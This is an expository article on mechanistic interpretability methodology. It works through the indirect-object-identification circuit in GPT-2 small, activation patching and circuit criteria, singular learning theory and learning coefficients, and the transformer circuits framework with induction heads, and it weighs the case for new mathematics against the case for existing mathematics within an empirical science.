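# The methodology of mechanistic interpretability: formal frameworks and natural-science accounts of trained networks

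## Trained networks and two ways of describing them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. They study what the parts inside the network do and how those parts work together. Early studies examined networks that classify images, but researchers now mainly study language models, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. They largely share their tools but disagree about what kind of work they are doing. Some hope to develop a mathematics of trained networks, with definitions and theorems, while others study a network much as a biologist studies an organism, by observation and experiment.

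### What training produces

A neural network is a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose the network's architecture, which is the number of layers and the operations each layer performs, in order. A procedure called gradient descent, rather than the engineers, sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in the outputs, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A trained network is the architecture together with the weights this procedure produces.

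GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is convenient to study because anyone can download its code and weights and recompute every step. Its input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Its output is a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. The code consists of instructions to multiply and add arrays of numbers and contains nothing about names or grammar. What the model can do with English depends on its weights, which no person wrote.

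*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. The model may learn a method that few people would have guessed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might add and carry, but the network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the situation to that of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body and the shape of every relevant molecule, but still has to work out how the body functions.

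### Activations, features and circuits

Running a network on one particular text produces a large number of intermediate results, the activations. Weights stay the same from text to text; activations change with each one. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, and in a transformer the activations have a simple layout. Each token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to that list. If h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, then

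h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + (output of the attention heads in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ).

An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each token so far a weighting and copies a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the weightings. Researchers say that the head "attends to" the tokens with large weightings. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

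Single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP, make poor units of study because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in a picture or positive sentiment in a sentence. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the space of activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that writers also use "feature" for the direction itself. It helps to distinguish the direction, which belongs to the network, from the property of the input that it represents.

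A space of a few hundred dimensions has room for only a few hundred mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features than that, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which would explain why one neuron responds to many things. Researchers often separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned list. By mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights, although some have since doubted how many of the listed features play a part in the computation.

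A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. It can be drawn as part of a graph of the whole calculation, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. The nodes may be heads and MLPs or, in more recent work, features. Researchers who propose a circuit are proposing a mechanism, a term Williams and colleagues take from the philosophy of science to mean parts and their activities, organised so that they produce a phenomenon.

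### The circuit for indirect object identification

According to Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery*, researchers before 2022 mostly probed or patched parts of a language model and did not trace a whole task from input to output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to trace the whole of one small task in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John".

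The team generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the network by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. One can solve the task by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the network does something similar, and which heads it uses.

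To find out, one has to intervene on the network. Ablation switches a component off. A crude method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with its average over sentences that followed the same template but contained three unrelated names. Averaging removes what varies between sentences, such as which name a head copies, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it copies a name.

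In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe it in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher runs the network on one sentence and saves its activations, runs it on a second sentence that differs in some chosen respect, overwrites one activation in the second run with its saved counterpart, and sees how the output changes. The experiment can detect only components that process the chosen difference. Patching an activation from an intact sentence into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one is enough, but corrupting only one changes nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results can also vary with the metric and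 the way the input is corrupted.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched only the direct path from one head to another, or from a head to the logits, so as to see which heads fed which. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence the main steps are these:

- At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, supply the same signal by another route.
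- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the next group of heads away from both occurrences of "John".
- Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, which is now "Mary".

One patching experiment illustrates the evidence behind such labels. The team took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from a sentence in which the first two names were swapped, and inserted them into the original run. The average score fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now scored higher. When the outputs came from a sentence in which the giver and the receiver had swapped roles, the average fell to −3.16. The heads evidently transmit both the position and the identity of the repeated name, and position has the larger effect.

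Two more classes of heads were unexpected. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues found the second class when they ablated all three name mover heads. The score dropped by only 5% because other heads compensated, and the team called eight of these backup name mover heads.

The backup heads showed that a circuit can look right but be incomplete, so the team set three criteria. F(M) is the average score of the whole network, and F(C) is the score that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit C.

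Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so the circuit alone must do about as well as the whole network. The difference was 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the whole network's score.

A complete circuit contains everything the network uses. If two identical routes run in parallel and either one suffices, a circuit with only one of them passes the faithfulness test but misses half the mechanism. The completeness test therefore removes the same set of components K from the circuit C and the network M, and checks whether |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K inside C. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but the circuit failed under a greedy search for the worst case, which found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, close to the full score of 3.56.

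Minimality requires every component v to contribute to the score F. There must be some set K of other components such that removing v after K has been removed changes F substantially, meaning that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every component changed the score by at least 1% of the score's original value, though some changed it by little more than that.

The team wanted more than faithfulness because a circuit can score close to the network and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads differed from the network's score by only 0.1, less than the full circuit did, but removing components at random showed that it was incomplete.

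The work soon became well known. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to audit GPT-2 small on it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit and its heads, though it credits the discovery to Anthropic (the researchers were at Redwood Research and Berkeley). But the circuit was found in a small model with an early method. *Interpretability in the Wild* did not explain the MLPs, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed the behaviour, and later researchers have raised doubts about such circuits in general.

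### Formal frameworks and natural-science accounts

The same paper contains two kinds of description. A natural-science account is based on observation and experiment, and further evidence may overturn it. The explanation in terms of heads that detect a repetition and heads that copy a name is such an account. Wang and colleagues compared their single task in a single model to the model organisms of biology. Their account also led to a prediction that if the network relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account did not cover, so it needs an extension.

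A formal framework is a set of mathematical definitions that let researchers state claims about a network exactly and then prove or check them. The graph, the circuit as a part of it, the function F and the three inequalities form a modest framework. An experiment can show that a circuit fails to meet the definition of completeness, but it cannot refute the definition itself. Critics can still argue that the definition picks out the wrong thing.

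Ayonrinde and Jaburi class interpretability as a natural science, but an unusual one because the object it studies is itself a mathematical function. Interpretability researchers already have the formalism and use experiments to understand it, whereas physicists look for a formalism that fits what they observe.

"Formal" has at least four meanings in these debates, and people who disagree about formal methods may have different ones in mind.

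A formal framework can be a notation for describing networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the transformer in an equivalent form that is slower to run but easier to reason about. Programmers usually stack the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Cutting that matrix into blocks shows that the result equals a sum of separate contributions, one for each head. Each contribution has the form (A ⊗ W_O W_V)·x, where x is the residual stream, A determines which tokens the head takes information from, and W_O W_V determines what it copies. This lets Wang and colleagues describe one head at a time, though using the notation does not show that an explanation is correct.

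It can mean a definition of a correct explanation. Examples are the three criteria and causal abstraction, which tests whether a simple algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness criterion compares outputs, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. *Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) uses category theory to describe which models a given user can interpret.

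A formal description can be a proof about one trained network. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on a sample of 100,000 sentences, but their 15 templates can generate many more. A proof would guarantee a minimum accuracy over every sentence the templates allow, and a compact proof would do so with far less computation than running the model on all of them.

Or it can mean a theory of training, which would use a network's data, architecture and training procedure to derive what it learns. Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads arise from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. With a theory of training, one could calculate whether dropout produces backup heads in this network and in others.

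### Where the researchers disagree

Some researchers believe interpretability will need new mathematics, with concepts made for deep learning. Others expect existing mathematics to be enough, used as a tool within an experimental science.

They also differ over whether trained networks are regular enough for general laws. The Alignment Forum post *on developing a mathematical theory of interpretability* argues for the mathematical approach but concedes that networks trained by gradient descent may not suit mathematical description the way nature does.

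Several explanations might pass the same formal test, and researchers disagree about how serious a problem that would be. Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition.

Researchers who study networks by observation have to determine whether an experiment has found a mechanism or an artefact of the experiment. For example, backup heads start copying names only after an ablation, so the intervention changes the behaviour that researchers are trying to observe.

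Researchers have not agreed on what a paper must show before others should accept its claim about a mechanism. A successful ablation, a correct prediction on new inputs and a theorem are all possible standards, but they take very different amounts of effort.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge interpretability work by the understanding it gives or by its uses. Sharkey and colleagues connect the two by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal.

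## The case for developing new mathematics

In early 2023, Spencer Becker-Kahn argued for a mathematics of trained networks in his post *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*. Many people are investing money and hope in studying the small parts of networks, and he argues that the hardest step will be making this work quickly and reliably on large models. He thinks it plausible that this step needs a far more general theory of deep learning than anyone has.

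Careful mathematics is slow because a mathematician has to find a precise, correct statement and then prove it. Engineering practice changes faster, and informal observations accumulate faster still. Mathematicians therefore tend to come late, adding rigour to results that others already believe or building a narrow model of one known phenomenon. Becker-Kahn calls this role reactive and thinks the best applied mathematics develops from it. At some point the abstractions "take on a life of their own" and lead to generalisations and predictions that nobody set out to find. He counts new theorems about old objects, such as matrices, as new mathematics.

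### Two analogies and their limits

His main analogy is algebraic topology, which assigns algebraic information to shapes. A shape has a hole if it has room for a sphere but not for the solid ball inside that sphere. This is easy to picture, but making it precise took a long time and starts with dull details, such as how to define the boundary of a triangle so that the order of its corners counts. For corners a, b and c, the boundary is [b,c] − [a,c] + [a,b]. The signs make the ends of the three edges cancel, so the boundary has no boundary of its own. A hole then shows up as something that has no boundary and isn't the boundary of anything in the shape. Nothing in the formula looks like a hole, but students who work through such definitions learn methods they can apply to shapes nobody has studied before.

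Becker-Kahn concludes from this that early interpretability theory, such as theorems about small artificial networks, may have to look remote from the question of how a large model reasons. He would let mathematicians pursue the questions they find most natural, even when the link to large models is not yet clear.

The second analogy is mathematical physics, in particular the representation theory of Lie groups, the mathematics of continuous symmetries such as rotation. Physicists use it to describe and predict, often by calculating with the right objects rather than by proving theorems. The theory matured because a large community of pure mathematicians also worked on related questions for their own reasons.

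He admits that mathematicians cannot apply their methods to any question they like, and that they discover in practice which questions the methods suit. He also admits that many early guesses about what to formalise will lead nowhere, and that trained networks may not lend themselves to mathematics the way nature does. The work would take experienced people many years, so he regards it as a bet that can succeed only if powerful AI is a long way off. When a commenter asked whether he had made progress, he said he had not really pursued the plan, mainly because too few others were working on it.

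Both analogies are successes picked in hindsight. They show that patient abstraction is sometimes worth the effort, but not how often, and they give a reader who doubts that deep learning has a deep theory no reason to reconsider. A worked example would be better evidence. In the same discussion, Becker-Kahn named singular learning theory as one of the closest things to what he had in mind, and it has since become the most developed candidate.

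### Singular learning theory

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the loss (the measure of error) rises like a parabola in every direction from the best parameters. Neural networks have neither property. If a network's output depends on two weights u and v only through their sum, raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Statisticians call such models singular, and Sumio Watanabe built a general theory of them in the 2000s.

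The theory measures how much room there is around the best weights. Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at weights w exceeds the lowest possible loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights for which K(w) is less than ε. Watanabe proved that as ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When m is 1 the logarithmic factor disappears and V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

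Two models with a single weight illustrate the exponent. If K(w) = w², the loss stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If K(w) = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The lengths are 0.02 and 0.2 at ε = 0.0001, and 0.0002 and 0.02 at ε = 0.00000001. The interval for the flatter function, w⁴, is therefore 10 times as long as the other at the first ε and 100 times as long at the second. A lower λ means that weights with loss below ε take up relatively more space as ε shrinks.

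A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2. The network that depends only on u + v has two weights, but K = (u + v)² and λ = 1/2, because changing the weights without changing their sum has no effect. We can therefore read 2λ as an effective number of parameters. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when halving an already small error.

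λ is always a fraction of whole numbers, which is far from obvious. The proof relies on a theorem in algebraic geometry that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, long before anyone applied it to learning machines. It allows a change of coordinates after which the loss near each point is a product of powers, and λ follows from the exponents. This fits the pattern Becker-Kahn describes rather well.

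Volume matters because of how a Bayesian learner works. Such a learner keeps every setting of the weights in play and gives each a posterior probability, proportional to its prior probability φ(w) times exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average loss on n examples. Adding this up over a region of weights gives a total Z_n, and F_n = −log Z_n is the region's free energy. The region with the lowest free energy holds the most probability. Watanabe's formula for a region around its best weights w* is

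F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n + smaller terms.

A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K(w) is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above. The integral is therefore about exp(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this product gives the two terms.

The formula trades accuracy against simplicity, and the balance depends on the number of training examples, n. Suppose one region has a loss that is 0.01 lower than another's but a learning coefficient that is 10 higher. The posterior concentrates on the simpler, less accurate region until 0.01n exceeds 10·log n, at about 9,100 examples, and then shifts to the more accurate one. Researchers call this shift a phase transition, and they hope that the sudden appearance of new abilities in networks during training has a similar cause.

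### Measuring trained networks

Watanabe's coefficient describes a whole model, whereas an interpretability researcher has one trained network. Lau and colleagues defined the local learning coefficient by measuring the volume only in a small ball around the weights that training has reached. Nobody can compute that volume directly in millions of dimensions, so they estimate the coefficient by shaking the weights:

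λ̂ = nβ · [average of L_n(w) over random w near w* − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

The random weights come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient towards lower loss, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards w*. If the loss at these weights is barely higher than at w*, the estimate is low and the solution counts as simple.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and are among the few networks with known exact coefficients. The estimates were close to the exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. No exact values are available for ordinary networks, so researchers compare estimates with one another, for example across the stages of a training run. Such work is called developmental interpretability. Carroll and colleagues used the local geometry of the loss to divide the training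 of small transformers into stages, in which the models become able to learn from examples in their input.

A single number for a network does not identify its parts. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, therefore borrowed an idea from physics, where one learns about a material from how it responds to a weak magnetic field. They shift the training data slightly, say towards computer code, and ask how the expected loss changes when only one component's weights are free to vary. The rate of change is the component's susceptibility χ. If φ is the rise in loss from varying that component's weights, h the size of the shift and ΔL the resulting change in the loss function, then

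χ = (1/nβ) · ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ⟨φ⟩ is the posterior average of φ. The second equality makes the method practical. It replaces a question about retraining on different data with a covariance that one can estimate by shaking the weights of the existing network. One can also compute χ for a single token in its context. After standardisation, a negative value suggests that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive value that it works against the prediction.

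Baker and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, computed each head's susceptibility to each token, and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The strongest pattern was nearly the same for every head and separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95.34% of the variation in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39%, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit, which continues a sequence by finding an earlier copy of it, from all the other heads. The same split appeared in all four networks the team trained from different random starts.

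Researchers had already found that circuit by ablation, so the experiment checks the method against a known answer. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters of susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. About half of the clusters (50.8%) match features from sparse autoencoders. *Patterning* (2026) uses the method in reverse, to change how a model develops. Reweighting the training data along the second pattern made the induction circuit form earlier or later in a small language model, which would be unlikely if the pattern were unrelated to the circuit.

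### A test in a billion-parameter model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry agrees with a circuit found by other means. They used Pythia-1B, a language model with a total of 144 heads and MLPs and 154 training checkpoints. The task was to close nested brackets of several types, such as ( [ ] ). A known solution is to keep a stack of the open brackets and close the latest one first.

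The team first used the usual interventions, without using geometry, and found a circuit of 26 components. When they removed the directions that encode the stack from the components that write it, accuracy on held-out strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random sets of the same number of directions left accuracy at about 60%. They then measured the geometry of the loss around each of the 144 components.

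At the end of training, the estimated learning coefficients ranked the components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Across training, changes in the curvature of the loss around a component correlated with changes in the effect of ablating it (median correlation 0.51), but most of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the model's median ablation effect instead of the component's own, the correlation was still 0.50. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the rank correlation at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

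Two other findings by Ji and colleagues bear on whether the new mathematics is needed. Ordinary curvature is zero both in a direction where the loss rises like w⁴ and in one where it does not rise at all, but the first adds 1/4 to the learning coefficient and the second adds nothing. They therefore computed the fourth-order correction separately. Within the range where the model's predictions stay the same, it was typically 0.032% of the estimate at the setting they report, so older tools would have given almost the same number. They also found that the standard sampling procedure moves each weight in this model by several times its typical size and changes the predictions, so earlier estimates for large models may not have been local. Surprisingly, the estimate from the standard procedure tracked the model's progress in learning how far back the last open bracket was, with a correlation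 of 0.46, while none of the local measures did.

This result comes from one model on one artificial task. It supports a link between geometry and mechanism, though a weaker one than results from the small models suggested. It does not establish how much of the link depends on singular learning theory in particular.

### Bayesian theory and gradient training

The main objection to the theory is that Watanabe's theorems describe Bayesian learners, and nobody trains a language model that way. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, follows a single path through the space of weights, using a small batch of examples at each step, and where it ends depends on where it began. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages of gradient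 training. A commenter on Joar Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* gives the example of networks trained on modular addition. Some of them memorise their examples even though they could represent the general rule, and the commenter thinks explaining this requires distinguishing Bayesian learning from gradient descent. The problem also affects applications. *Patterning* acknowledges in a footnote that its reasoning assumes gradient descent finds the solutions the posterior favours.

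Defenders of the theory reply that gradient descent behaves like a random sampler because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the long-run distribution of the weights is approximately a tempered posterior (a Bayesian posterior made flatter or sharper by a temperature) when steps and batches are small and the noise varies only slowly with the weights. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that if the weights settle into a steady local distribution, it is in effect a tempered posterior adjusted for which regions the process can easily reach. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that noisy dynamics drift from less singular regions towards more singular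 ones, although the algorithm it studies adds extra noise that ordinary gradient descent lacks.

Lau and colleagues also found some experimental support for the theory when they trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Larger steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower learning coefficients and higher accuracy on new images. Together, these results make the theory a reasonable guide to what happens near a solution late in training. They do not establish that gradient descent selects between distant solutions as the posterior would, and explaining sudden new abilities as phase transitions requires something like this. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, accepts that the connection between Bayesian phase transitions and the transitions observed in training is not obvious. He proposes looking, case by case, for a Bayesian transition that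 underlies the observed one.

Skalse's own criticism would stand even if networks were Bayesian. The learning coefficient measures how simple a function is for a particular model to represent, and he constructs a model of polynomials in which the function with the lower coefficient is the less plausible guess. The theory therefore cannot by itself explain why neural networks do well on new data. Murfet largely agreed. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but not why neural networks do so on natural data, and he now values it for studying phase transitions and emerging structure. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, adds that the number of examples needed to guarantee the theory's predictions may, in the worst case, grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, though he grants that far fewer often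 suffice in practice.

### Has AI removed the speed objection?

Becker-Kahn wrote when people still had to find nearly every proof themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. AI systems have also begun to help with the mathematics of AI safety. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls on mathematicians to join the field and describes an automated pipeline that writes Lean proofs about when two programs will cooperate if they can read each other's code.

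A machine that is good at long technical proofs could matter a good deal for singular learning theory. Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few kinds of network because they are so hard to derive, and such a machine might extend the list. It might also weaken the assumptions needed to show that gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. Researchers can already state both problems precisely enough for a machine to work on them.

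Becker-Kahn said that both finding the right statement and proving it were slow. Levine gives the example of a tool that returns a correct, machine-checked proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The checker doesn't detect the problem, because the error is in the specification. Several of the hard questions in this section are also about finding the right statement. Murfet says that nobody knows what "natural" data means in the claim that networks generalise well on it, so there is no theorem to prove yet. Another question about the choice of definition is whether the learning coefficient of an attention head is a good measure of the head's role. Ji and colleagues had to build a circuit by hand and run thousands of measurements to get a partial answer.

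AI systems may also come to propose good definitions, but even many correct proofs are weak evidence that they can, because someone must still judge whether a definition captures what researchers want to know about a network. Becker-Kahn also complained that theory develops more slowly than the networks change. That may remain true, since tools that help mathematicians also help engineers. The speed objection has therefore weakened for questions that researchers can already state exactly, but much less for choosing what to state.

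Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, but they are willing to give up some rigour. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case guarantees, and they expect the theory to develop like a science rather than a branch of mathematics.

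## The case for using existing mathematics within an empirical science

In a comment on Becker-Kahn's post *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability*, one reader granted that interpretability might need new mathematics but thought this "far from certain". As evidence, the reader pointed to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which "just uses existing mathematics: tensor algebra". The commenter is very probably Roman Leventov, because the comment quotes a passage word for word from his essay *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research* and recommends the programme the essay describes.

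Leventov thinks there are already plenty of general theories of deep networks, but too few connections between them, from general theories of cognition through theories of deep learning to explanations of particular circuits. For example, researchers often compare sudden changes during training to phase transitions in physics. As far as he knew, nobody had derived a falsifiable prediction about networks from a physical theory of such transitions. Singular learning theory has since become one attempt to do so. He argues that we build theories to understand, predict and control things, so if several existing theories together let us do that, we don't need a new one made for the purpose.

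He is proposing a research programme, and he does not work through any of the connections in the comment. Some of them are very speculative, such as identifying a network's features with "quantum reference frames". The transformer framework is a better test of his view, because readers can follow every step and see how much the existing mathematics helps.

### A transformer with one layer

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. They also left out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), which complicate the algebra without changing its structure much.

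Let t(i) be the token at position i, written as a long list of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token it is. The matrix W_E turns a token into a residual stream, and the matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into logits. In between, head h takes a mixture of the streams at the positions so far, giving position j the weight A_h(i, j), and multiplies the mixture by its copying matrix OV_h = W_O W_V. The head adds the result to the stream at position i, which becomes

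x(i) = W_E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · OV_h W_E t(j).

Multiplying by W_U gives the logits:

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · W_U OV_h W_E t(j).

The model is now a sum of paths from input to output. The direct path, W_U W_E, bypasses the heads and depends only on the current token, so it can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head adds a term to the sum.

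A head's term has two parts that one can study separately. The matrix W_U OV_h W_E, called the OV circuit (for output and value), determines how a token changes the logits if the head attends to it. The weights A_h(i, j) come from a different calculation. From position i the head computes a query, W_Q x(i), and from each position j a key, W_K x(j). The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the first layer the streams are just W_E t(i) and W_E t(j), so with QK_h = W_Qᵀ W_K,

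score_h(i, j) = t(i)ᵀ · W_Eᵀ QK_h W_E · t(j).

The matrix in the middle is the QK circuit (for query and key), which determines where the head attends.

Both circuits are tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so one can read off what the head does from their entries. Each head acts on triples of an earlier token, the present token and the next one, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. The algebra also explains some odd mistakes that would be hard to understand from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a head has learned that after "keep" earlier in the text, "in" should lead to "mind" and "at" should lead to "bay". The present word affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but not what it copies from it. The head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind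 in the weights.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, however, the table for one OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. They fully understand the algorithm, but nobody can keep all the entries in mind.

Elhage and colleagues needed a definition of copying to summarise the tables, and finding one was harder than the algebra. Many heads seem to copy, in that attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. They measured this by the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, which are the factors by which it scales certain combinations of tokens without otherwise changing them. Positive eigenvalues suggest copying, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. But the measure can mislead. For a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (3,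 2) and (−2, −1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues considered other definitions but were not sure that any of them fully captured copying.

### Two layers and the induction head

A head in a second layer reads residual streams that the first layer has already changed. It can use the output of an earlier head in its query, its key, or the information it copies. An induction head uses that output in its key.

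Suppose one head in the first layer always attends to the previous token, and let P be its copying matrix. After the first layer, the stream at position j contains two terms of interest:

x(j) = W_E t(j) + P W_E t(j−1) + other terms.

A head in the second layer computes its score from these streams. Multiplying out x(i)ᵀ QK x(j) gives several terms, one of which is

t(i)ᵀ · W_Eᵀ QK P W_E · t(j−1).

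This term compares the present token with the token before position j. If the matrix in the middle has large positive entries on its diagonal, the score is high whenever the two are the same. Suppose "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text and the present token is "Mr" again. The head attends to "Dursley" because the token before it was "Mr". If the head's OV circuit copies, "Dursley" becomes more likely as the next token.

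A model with one layer can't do this, because its attention score depends on the tokens at positions i and j but not on which token came before j. It can at best copy an earlier token to places where that token would be plausible anyway.

The derivation shows that a transformer can build an induction head, and Elhage and colleagues tested whether trained transformers do. They gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow each other was useless. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. They also checked the two matrices that the explanation depends on, which match and copy tokens, and found that both had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. They had selected these heads because the previous-token head had a large effect on their keys, but a large effect could have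 been negative, so the check was not circular.

Experiments were also necessary to decide which paths matter. Two layers of 12 heads give one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 paths through a head in each layer. The algebra treats all of them alike. Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention weights, held them fixed, and reran the model in a way that removed all the two-head paths at once. This had little effect on the model's loss, so they could ignore those paths in this model, though they suspected that such paths matter more in larger ones. (The induction head does not count as a two-head path here, because the first head only influences where the second one attends.)

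They later corrected one of the measurements. Their software had calculated the size of a product of matrices with a shortcut that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the measure of size they wanted. The basic explanation still held, but the corrected figures showed more interaction between heads than they had reported, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

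### What was new in the framework

Elhage and colleagues said that most of their mathematical observations were not novel. Dong and colleagues had already derived the same sum over paths while studying what self-attention networks can express. Elhage and colleagues contributed by using this mathematics to work out what particular heads do, and by discovering induction heads, an empirical finding. Leventov's description of the framework is therefore fair.

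But the framework covers only part of a transformer. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard model, and they cannot be multiplied out into paths because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its total input. The simplest such function replaces negative numbers with zero. If one path contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −3, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. Applying the function to each path separately would give 2 and 0, which do not add up to that output, so the algebra does not determine how much of the output to attribute to each path.

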